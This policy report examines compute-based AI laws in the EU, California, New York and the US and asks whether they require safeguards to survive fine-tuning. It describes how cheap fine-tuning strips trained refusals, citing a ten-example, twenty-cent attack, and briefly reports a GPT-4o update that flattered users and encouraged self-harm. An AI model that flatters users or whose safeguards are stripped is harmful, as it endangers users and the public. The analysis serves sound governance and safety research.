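# Compute-based legal thresholds and the tamper resistance of AI safeguards to fine-tuning

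## Training compute, open weights and why fine-tuning matters

A compute-based legal threshold imposes duties on an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the computation used to train it passes a stated amount. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 American executive order contained another until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Tamper resistance is how well a model's built-in safeguards survive when somebody deliberately alters it. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of data. Fine-tuning takes so little computation that rules based on computation mostly don't cover it. A law based on training compute could still require safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, but its drafters would need to know how much computation training and fine-tuning each take, and why the amounts differ so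 much.

### Counting training compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate.

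For language models there is a shortcut. These models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, therefore offers this approximation for dense models, meaning those that use all their parameters on every token:

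training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

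There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to calculate it. For its 10²⁵ threshold, the AI Act adds up the compute used for pre-training (the long first run on general data), for generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, and for any fine-tuning before deployment. It excludes purely diagnostic work such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so a developer can test its safeguards heavily without pushing its model over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They note that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute, and took about 14% in the most extreme case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Other developers also fine-tune the same base model many times, so measuring the compute each time would be a heavy burden and provide very little information.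 Counting only pre-training seems right for identifying powerful models, but it leaves out fine-tuning, the operation most likely to break a safeguard.

### Why compute became the trigger

Compute is a practical measure for regulators. A developer can calculate it before training by multiplying parameters by tokens, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists. Compute is also a single number, whereas a benchmark score depends on the choice of test and how hard the developer tuned for it. Cloud companies can check how much hardware a customer used without reading the customer's code or data. Cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, at 2024 rental prices and excluding staff. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large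 training runs are hard to hide because of the power they draw, and that governments can restrict the chips. Ansari also points out that the American and European regimes have in practice relied on figures that developers report themselves.

Training compute gives regulators a rough indication of a model's danger because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

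Training compute has become a cruder proxy for a model's ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end of that range, a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem, which is that developers now get much of their improvement after pre-training or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

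Heim and Koessler propose using the compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which protections the developer must add. Tamper resistance is one such protection. On their reasoning, a compute threshold could determine which developers have to demonstrate tamper resistance, but the amount of resistance would have to be determined by measuring the safeguard.

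### Open weights and the safeguards that travel with them

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training data or code. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, hospitals run it without sending records elsewhere, and countries that lack the chips to train a large model adapt an existing one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) treats this last benefit as inseparable from the risk, because anyone with the access a ministry needs to adapt a model can also strip its protections.

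A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them openly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

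Open release also makes some protections easy to remove. On a company's website, the public uses a system, which is a model plus other software, often including filters that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. The filters run on the company's machines. A developer can publish them along with the weights, but a person running the model at home can leave them off, so Casper and colleagues treat them as trivial to disable. Any protection an open-weight model has against a determined user must therefore be in the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred participants helped to shape, states that open-weight models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse.

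Developers have three main ways to put a safeguard there, and they leave an attacker with quite different jobs.

**Trained refusal** is a familiar safeguard. After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on sample conversations and on people's preferences between answers until it declines harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer them is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the model's tendency to refuse.

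**Unlearning** targets a model's knowledge. The developer trains the model further to do badly on a chosen subject, such as the biology relevant to weapons, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that unlearning generally had not lasted longer than refusal, and that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove existing safeguards of either type. They proposed rehearsing the attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks fail. They also noted that resistance alone is a poor measure of success, because a developer could make a model very hard to tamper with by overwriting its weights with noise, which would make it useless.

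**Data filtering** comes before both. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and an attacker has to find that material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues judge from the work so far that this produces more durable safeguards when the filter covers a whole field of science or engineering, but does little for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear what a filter could do about hacking, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. One filtering pipeline they describe used less than 1% of the compute of the training run, though it also removed many harmless documents.

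Developers have to filter training data before pre-training, and a developer who discovers a bad filter at the end of the run may have to start again. A legal duty triggered by estimated training compute could apply early enough to prompt filtering, unlike one that first applies at release. This advantage of compute triggers doesn't depend on how well they track risk.

Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can make a model more tamper-resistant only by increasing the work this takes.

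### The mismatch of scale

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning uses the same basic operations as pre-training but differs in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. They say many people think fine-tuning needs no immediate oversight because it is useful, nearly everybody does it, and it seldom adds much to a model's general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos would still count fine-tuning once it reaches 15% of the original training compute, because a developer could use a great deal of it to lift a model past a threshold unnoticed.

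Someone who wants to remove a safeguard isn't trying to improve the model's general abilities and can use far less than 15%. The six-operations rule also applies to fine-tuning that updates every parameter, and because the number of parameters is the same in both stages, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. Suppose an attacker takes the Commission's model, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 3.3 million, roughly the text of two dozen novels. That would take 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used for pre-training. One chip working at 150 trillion operations a second, the effective speed in another of the Commission's examples, would need about sixteen years for the pre-training and a little over eight minutes for the fine-tuning. The figure of 3.3 million tokens is an illustration, not a finding about any safeguard, but real attacks have needed fewer.

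Researchers still cite an early demonstration by Qi and colleagues (2023), *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for under $0.20, overrode many of its refusals. That figure is the 2023 cost of undoing trained refusals, and it does not apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material. A policy brief from the same team, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), noted that companies had spent a great deal of money on the safeguards that twenty cents of fine-tuning removed.

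Under European rules, a person who modifies a model becomes legally responsible as its provider only if the modification is significant, which depends largely on how much compute it uses. Gomes concludes that modifications that remove safeguards fall below the threshold because they need negligible compute. Legislators count the compute used to build a model, which doesn't indicate how much would be needed to remove its safeguards.

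The cost that matters is what the most capable likely attacker would spend to remove a model's safeguards once. Under the framework from Tse and colleagues, that attacker can then share the stripped model, and later users don't have to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models in circulation that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This reasoning applies less fully to the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that these take substantial compute and skill even to run, let alone to fine-tune, so the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Fine-tuning a bigger model also costs proportionately more per token.

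That figure has a natural upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pre-training, because an attacker with that much could train a new model without safeguards. A legal requirement would have to set a figure somewhere in the wide range between a few cents and the cost of training a new model.

### Closed models

These concerns also apply to some closed models, because many companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the company trains a private copy of the model on it, and the customer uses the copy without seeing the parameters. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result came from such a service. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open one than the usual debate assumes. They also found that ordinary,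 harmless training data weakened safeguards to some extent, so a customer can weaken them unintentionally.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps some control. It can screen the data that customers upload, filter what the altered model produces, and run its own safety training again. Henderson and colleagues thought in early 2024 that none of these measures was foolproof, and in their experiments, training on data with nothing overtly harmful in it could still break the model's refusals. Even so, a regulator could reasonably treat a monitored service differently from a public download.

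Someone who steals a closed model's weights has everything that a downloader of an open-weight model has. The company's filters run on its own servers, so they don't protect the stolen copy. The only safeguards left are those the developer had already built into the weights. The European Commission reads the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents as covering the exfiltration of model parameters, but a report comes after the weights have been stolen.

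## What existing compute-based laws say about modified models

When someone fine-tunes a model that another company trained, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the result. Several have set a modification threshold, a second compute figure above which the altered model counts as a new one with a new responsible party. All of these thresholds are far higher than the compute an attacker needs to remove a model's trained refusals. As of December 2026, the closest thing to a requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning is one measure in a voluntary European code, which doesn't specify how much fine-tuning they must survive. A California bill would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

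### The two European tiers

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put a model in the first tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech is excluded because its task is too narrow, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be included. Developers in this tier mainly have to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

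The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. The threshold is unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The Commission must change it when technical progress requires it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

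Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers in the second tier to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers are not exempt from these duties. The Act's text leaves the choice of mitigations to the developer, and Article 55 has no separate clause on fine-tuning.

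A developer may argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP should leave the second tier because it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. But the European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to reclassify a model. A developer with an excellent tamper-resistant safeguard would therefore still owe all the second-tier duties, though it could count the safeguard towards its duty to mitigate. This is sensible if the goal is to regulate tamper resistance, because the developer has to keep defending its claims about the safeguard to the regulator.

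### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy in Europe

The model's "provider" owes these duties. The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer who alters the model, becomes the provider of the altered version. In the guidelines, the Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

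A company that adapts a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider once it uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the adaptation. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same new data takes more compute in a bigger model, and it wanted to treat people who modify large and small models equally.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the model's tier. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. It is usually stricter than the limit based on the model's actual compute, because most models in a tier used more compute than the tier's minimum. For the model in the example, it is a sixth of that limit. People who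 modify open-weight models will often be able to avoid the fallback, since the number of parameters is public and they only need the number of training tokens to make an estimate. If the Commission raises the 10²⁵ threshold, the higher fallback value will rise too.

For the Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters, the modification threshold is 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. A person could repeat the illustrative fine-tuning run on 3.3 million tokens more than 300,000 times before reaching it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines don't settle whether a modifier has to count successive modifications together, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

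Someone who fine-tunes on a small scale currently has little reason to expect the European Commission to treat them as a provider. The Commission tells the public that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and it presents the high threshold as a deliberate protection for people who build on existing models. A lawyer could still argue that a modifier can become a provider below that threshold. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a model that can help someone make a weapon is plausibly such a change, however little compute it takes. Orrick agrees that compute is not the only criterion that could trigger provider status. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the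 Act authoritatively.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't do much to stop attackers either. Under the Act, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A person who strips a model's safeguards at home and keeps the copy does not supply it to anyone. Someone who posts the copy anonymously may not be acting commercially and would be hard to find. Those complying with a lower threshold would be the start-ups and public bodies that adapt models for ordinary purposes.

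Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the one-third compute threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible, even though it didn't make the change, but sees a possible exception if the modifier sells the altered model under its own name or trademark.

The European Commission's reason for the one-third rule supports Orrick's inference. Above one third, the Commission moves the systemic-risk duties to the modifier because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. But a provider can foresee that someone might remove a model's refusals with a few minutes of fine-tuning, since researchers have demonstrated this publicly since 2023. If foreseeability determines who holds the duties, the original provider should already be including such small fine-tuning attacks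 in its own risk assessment.

Orrick suggests that providers protect themselves with contract clauses that require licensees to report their fine-tuning, submit to audits and stay within agreed limits. These clauses suit commercial customers better than open release. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a developer has to let anyone modify the model freely, although the Commission allows safety terms that restrict its use in areas of significant risk. A developer in the systemic-risk tier doesn't qualify for the exemptions anyway, so it could forbid people to remove the safeguards, though an attacker would presumably ignore the licence.

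The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service trains its own model on a customer's data and keeps the weights on its own machines, so the Commission could well treat the company as the modifier. The altered version would then count as a later stage of the same model, and the company's original duties would still apply.

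If the original model is in the first tier, a modifier that crosses the one-third threshold only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The original provider remains responsible for the rest. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the evaluation, mitigation, incident-reporting and security duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and calls the criterion forward-looking.

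### The Code of Practice

Developers in the systemic-risk tier can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another approach is adequate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security.

Measure 5.1 of the Code, on safety mitigations, is the closest the European regime comes to requiring tamper resistance. Signatories must make their mitigations robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests). They must also take account of how they will release the model, so a developer that intends to publish its weights has to plan for an attacker who has them.

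The Code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a model's safeguards must withstand. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, which defines tiers of risk, explains when a risk is acceptable and outlines the mitigations needed at each tier. Two developers could require very different levels of tamper resistance and both comply, if each can justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

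Samwald and colleagues added a general expectation that signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art. For tamper resistance this may require little, because even the best available safeguard could be cheap to remove. The rule on acceptable risk is potentially stronger. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, and if the risks aren't acceptable, it must add mitigations and assess the risks again. Suppose a developer finds that anyone can remove its model's safeguards for a few dollars, and that the stripped model gives serious help with a biological weapon. If the developer's framework treats that risk as unacceptable, it cannot release the weights without breaching the Code. But developers write their own frameworks, so the rule's strength depends heavily on how the AI Office responds to a lenient one.

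The Code also gives examples of mitigations, which according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin include fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access. Phased access starts with registered users of an application programming interface (API), who can use the model without holding its weights. Trained refusals are easy to undo, but phased access gives the developer time to discover dangerous uses before it publishes the weights.

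Signatories have to review their frameworks at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. One such reason, according to Samwald and colleagues, is that mitigations have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. If a researcher published a much cheaper way to undo a safeguard, a signatory that used the safeguard would probably have to reassess, and could then change its plans for the next model.

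The Code has limited legal force, since adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, notes that only a harmonised standard, a technical standard prepared at the Commission's request, would create a presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, which have published prominent open-weight models, are not on the list. They must meet the same Article 55 duties if their systemic-risk models are on the European market, but they haven't promised to make safeguards robust to fine-tuning.

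The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model, though a recall wouldn't reach downloaded weights. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

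So far the AI Office has mostly talked to companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach based on technical discussions, with formal powers used only if those fail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. A similar request could cover how a developer tested its safeguards against fine-tuning.

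### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature dealt with fine-tuning more directly in SB 1047, passed in 2024 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The bill applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's full duties. A state agency was to revise both compute thresholds every year from 2027.

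For new models, the cost condition would have been harder to meet than the compute condition. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to spend $100 million. For fine-tuning, the compute condition would have been harder to meet, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $21 million at the same rate, well above the $10 million minimum.

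Below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer kept responsibility for what the bill called "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

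The bill defined "post-training modification" to include removing a model's safeguards against misuse. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol describing in detail how its tests would assess the risks of such modifications. A developer couldn't have satisfied this by testing only the model it planned to release, because it would have had to consider what the model could do after somebody altered it, which in practice means trying the alterations.

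As in the European code, the amount of resistance required was left to judgment. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks, and how the developer compared with others making similarly powerful models. That comparison could have helped a developer with weak safeguards if everyone else's were weak too. But no factor was conclusive, so a court could still have found it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model that nobody knew how to protect.

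The definition of a derivative also had a gap. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 prices above, that would have covered runs of roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy whose safeguards someone had removed for twenty cents would therefore have been neither a covered model nor a derivative.

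The legislature probably didn't intend this gap, and a court might have found a way around it. The bill included an instruction to interpret it liberally. Its duty to test for post-training modifications applied however little a modification cost, and a prosecutor could have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" whatever a copy stripped of its safeguards did. Still, the gap existed because a single cost condition in the definition of a derivative excluded the cheapest ways of removing safeguards.

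Other parts of the bill would have done little about fine-tuning that uses little compute. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, which would not have included an attacker who needs one chip for a few minutes. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million.

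Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of using training compute to decide which models to cover. It applies less to the duty concerning derivatives, because a legislature could impose that duty on any model that testing had shown to be dangerous.

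### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law has no separate threshold for modifications. The 10²⁶ count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²⁵ would have a frontier model.

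This method of counting stops a company from staying under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. People who fine-tune somebody else's model with little computing power don't become frontier developers, because the definition depends on how much computing power they themselves have used or intend to use. It is less clear how the definition applies when two companies each contribute a large part of the training.

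SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not require safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, and it omits the reasonable-care duty that was in SB 1047. A large developer can choose whether to promise in its framework to test its safeguards against fine-tuning, but if it does, it must keep the promise or risk a penalty of up to $1 million.

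New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it does not require tamper resistance or cover small-scale fine-tuners.

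### American federal rules

The federal government briefly had its own threshold for modified models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights, which anyone abroad could already download. If a company trained published weights further and kept the result private, the new model stayed exempt as long as the further training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the model's training operations, whichever was higher.

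For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the two limits are the same. For one trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the allowance would have been 5 × 10²⁵, less than a third of what a modifier could use under the European guidelines before becoming a provider. But the department was trying to control who obtained powerful models, and the allowance did not depend on safeguards. A person could have removed every safeguard from a published model and exported the result without a licence. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

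In 2026 the Trump administration started a safety review of advanced models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government has published little about how the review works. MacCarthy wrote in August that it apparently left out both American and Chinese open-weight models (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). He attributed this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy also doubted that the review was voluntary, since a company that refused might face export controls or another intervention.

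A common argument for exempting open-weight models from review is that the review would be pointless, because users can remove the safeguards the government has examined. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, including by fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to go without safeguards. The reply is right, but it overlooks the control that a company keeps over a model it hosts. Reviewers who tested an open-weight model only in its original state would learn little about the versions attackers would use. They would learn more by fine-tuning the model themselves and recording how much effort it took to restore the dangerous abilities, so the objection is to reviews that test only the original model.

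### Modification thresholds compared

| Law or programme | Status in December 2026 | Modification threshold | Duties below the threshold | Duties above the threshold | Must safeguards survive fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | One third of the original training compute. If unknown: about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for systemic-risk models, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for others | None for the modifier. The original provider remains responsible, on Orrick's reading | The modifier documents its changes. For a systemic-risk model it also notifies the Commission, evaluates the model and mitigates risks | Only under the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets no amount |
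| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | The original developer takes reasonable care over derivatives, though the definition leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies | The fine-tuner takes on a developer's full duties | Not expressly; developers would have had to test for the removal of safeguards and take reasonable care |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None. A developer's later fine-tuning counts towards 10²⁶ operations | None at or below 10²⁶ in total | Above 10²⁶ in total, the developer publishes reports and discloses incidents; large developers also follow a published framework | No |
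| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None for small-scale fine-tuning; the main threshold is 10²⁶ operations | None for small-scale fine-tuners | Large developers publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Rescission announced in May 2025 | For derivatives of published weights, 10²⁵ operations or 10% of training, whichever is higher | No export licence needed | The derivative loses its exemption and may need an export licence | No |
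| US federal review of 2026 | Voluntary | None made public | Open-weight models apparently excluded, according to MacCarthy | None made public | No public requirement |

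## Ways to write a tamper-resistance duty into law

A law on tamper resistance needs a trigger, which determines the models it covers, and a duty, which determines what their safeguards must withstand. Training compute is a workable trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But compute doesn't show whether the developer has met the duty, because one model can have a strong safeguard while another trained with the same compute has none. Drafters can therefore change the trigger and the duty separately. For example, they can add a second trigger if the first misses dangerous models, or require more resistance from the same models if attacks get cheaper.

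### Dangerous models below the trigger

A compute trigger misses small models with a dangerous speciality, such as some models trained on DNA or protein sequences. The European Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model depends on what the model generates as well as on compute, so a model that generates only biological sequences would probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models however much compute its developer used. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold wouldn't cover these models, because it applies only to general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones.

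A tamper-resistance law could copy the separate, lower threshold that the revoked American executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was 10²³ operations. Drafters could instead cover any model that reaches a dangerous score in testing. That would track the danger more closely, but developers would not know whether the law applied to a model until after they had trained it, when it would be too late to filter the training data.

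Developers can also make a more capable model without using more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways of doing this and proposed an adjustment to the threshold for each.

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to take a model just under it and call further general training fine-tuning. One proposal would therefore count fine-tuning toward the threshold if it uses more than 15% of the original compute. The figure comes from published scaling experiments in which a model's error varied by about 1% through chance. The proposal therefore looks for an improvement of about 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute, and rounds up. Because the 15% figure is an estimate of the smallest gain in general ability that anyone could reliably detect, drafters can't use it to decide how much fine-tuning a safeguard should survive.

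Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, saves much more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student can match its teacher with up to ten times less compute. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never sell it, and market a student that falls below the threshold. They propose either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for students, to 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe. A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. For these enlarged models, they suggest a European threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious.

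The fourth way is to let a model compute for longer when it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. Covering every student model trained from a large teacher seems the most robust proposal, because a regulator needs to know only which teacher the developer used. Adding inference compute would work badly for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model decides how much to use, and the developer can't know this at release.

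### The responsibility gap

The argument for placing the tamper-resistance duty on the original developer starts from the modification thresholds in existing law. In Europe, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only by using more than a third of the original training compute. If someone strips a model's safeguards with less than that, nobody owes these duties for the stripped copy unless the original developer does. If the developer does owe them, its safeguards should hold against every modification up to the threshold, beyond which the modifier takes on the duties. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.3 million of computing at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

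No existing law states this requirement. It is inferred from how the rules fit together, and the modification threshold is better evidence of where the original developer's responsibility ends than of how strong the safeguard must be. The original developer can foresee small modifications, so it is reasonable to make the developer manage their risks. But it could do so without a safeguard that holds all the way to the threshold, by keeping the weights private or showing that the model has no dangerous abilities for a modification to unlock. The European Commission also didn't base the one-third figure on what an attacker might spend.

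The gap may also be smaller than the compute figures suggest, because *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. A company that sold a model stripped of its safeguards could arguably become its provider after very little fine-tuning, though the law would still not reach a person who strips a model in secret.

Critics can object that a modifier who causes harm is already liable under other laws. Gomes lists several, including civil and criminal liability for foreseeable harm and the European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to companies that deploy modified models. If a company weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for a call centre, ordinary liability may well be enough, because victims can identify the company and it probably has assets or insurance.

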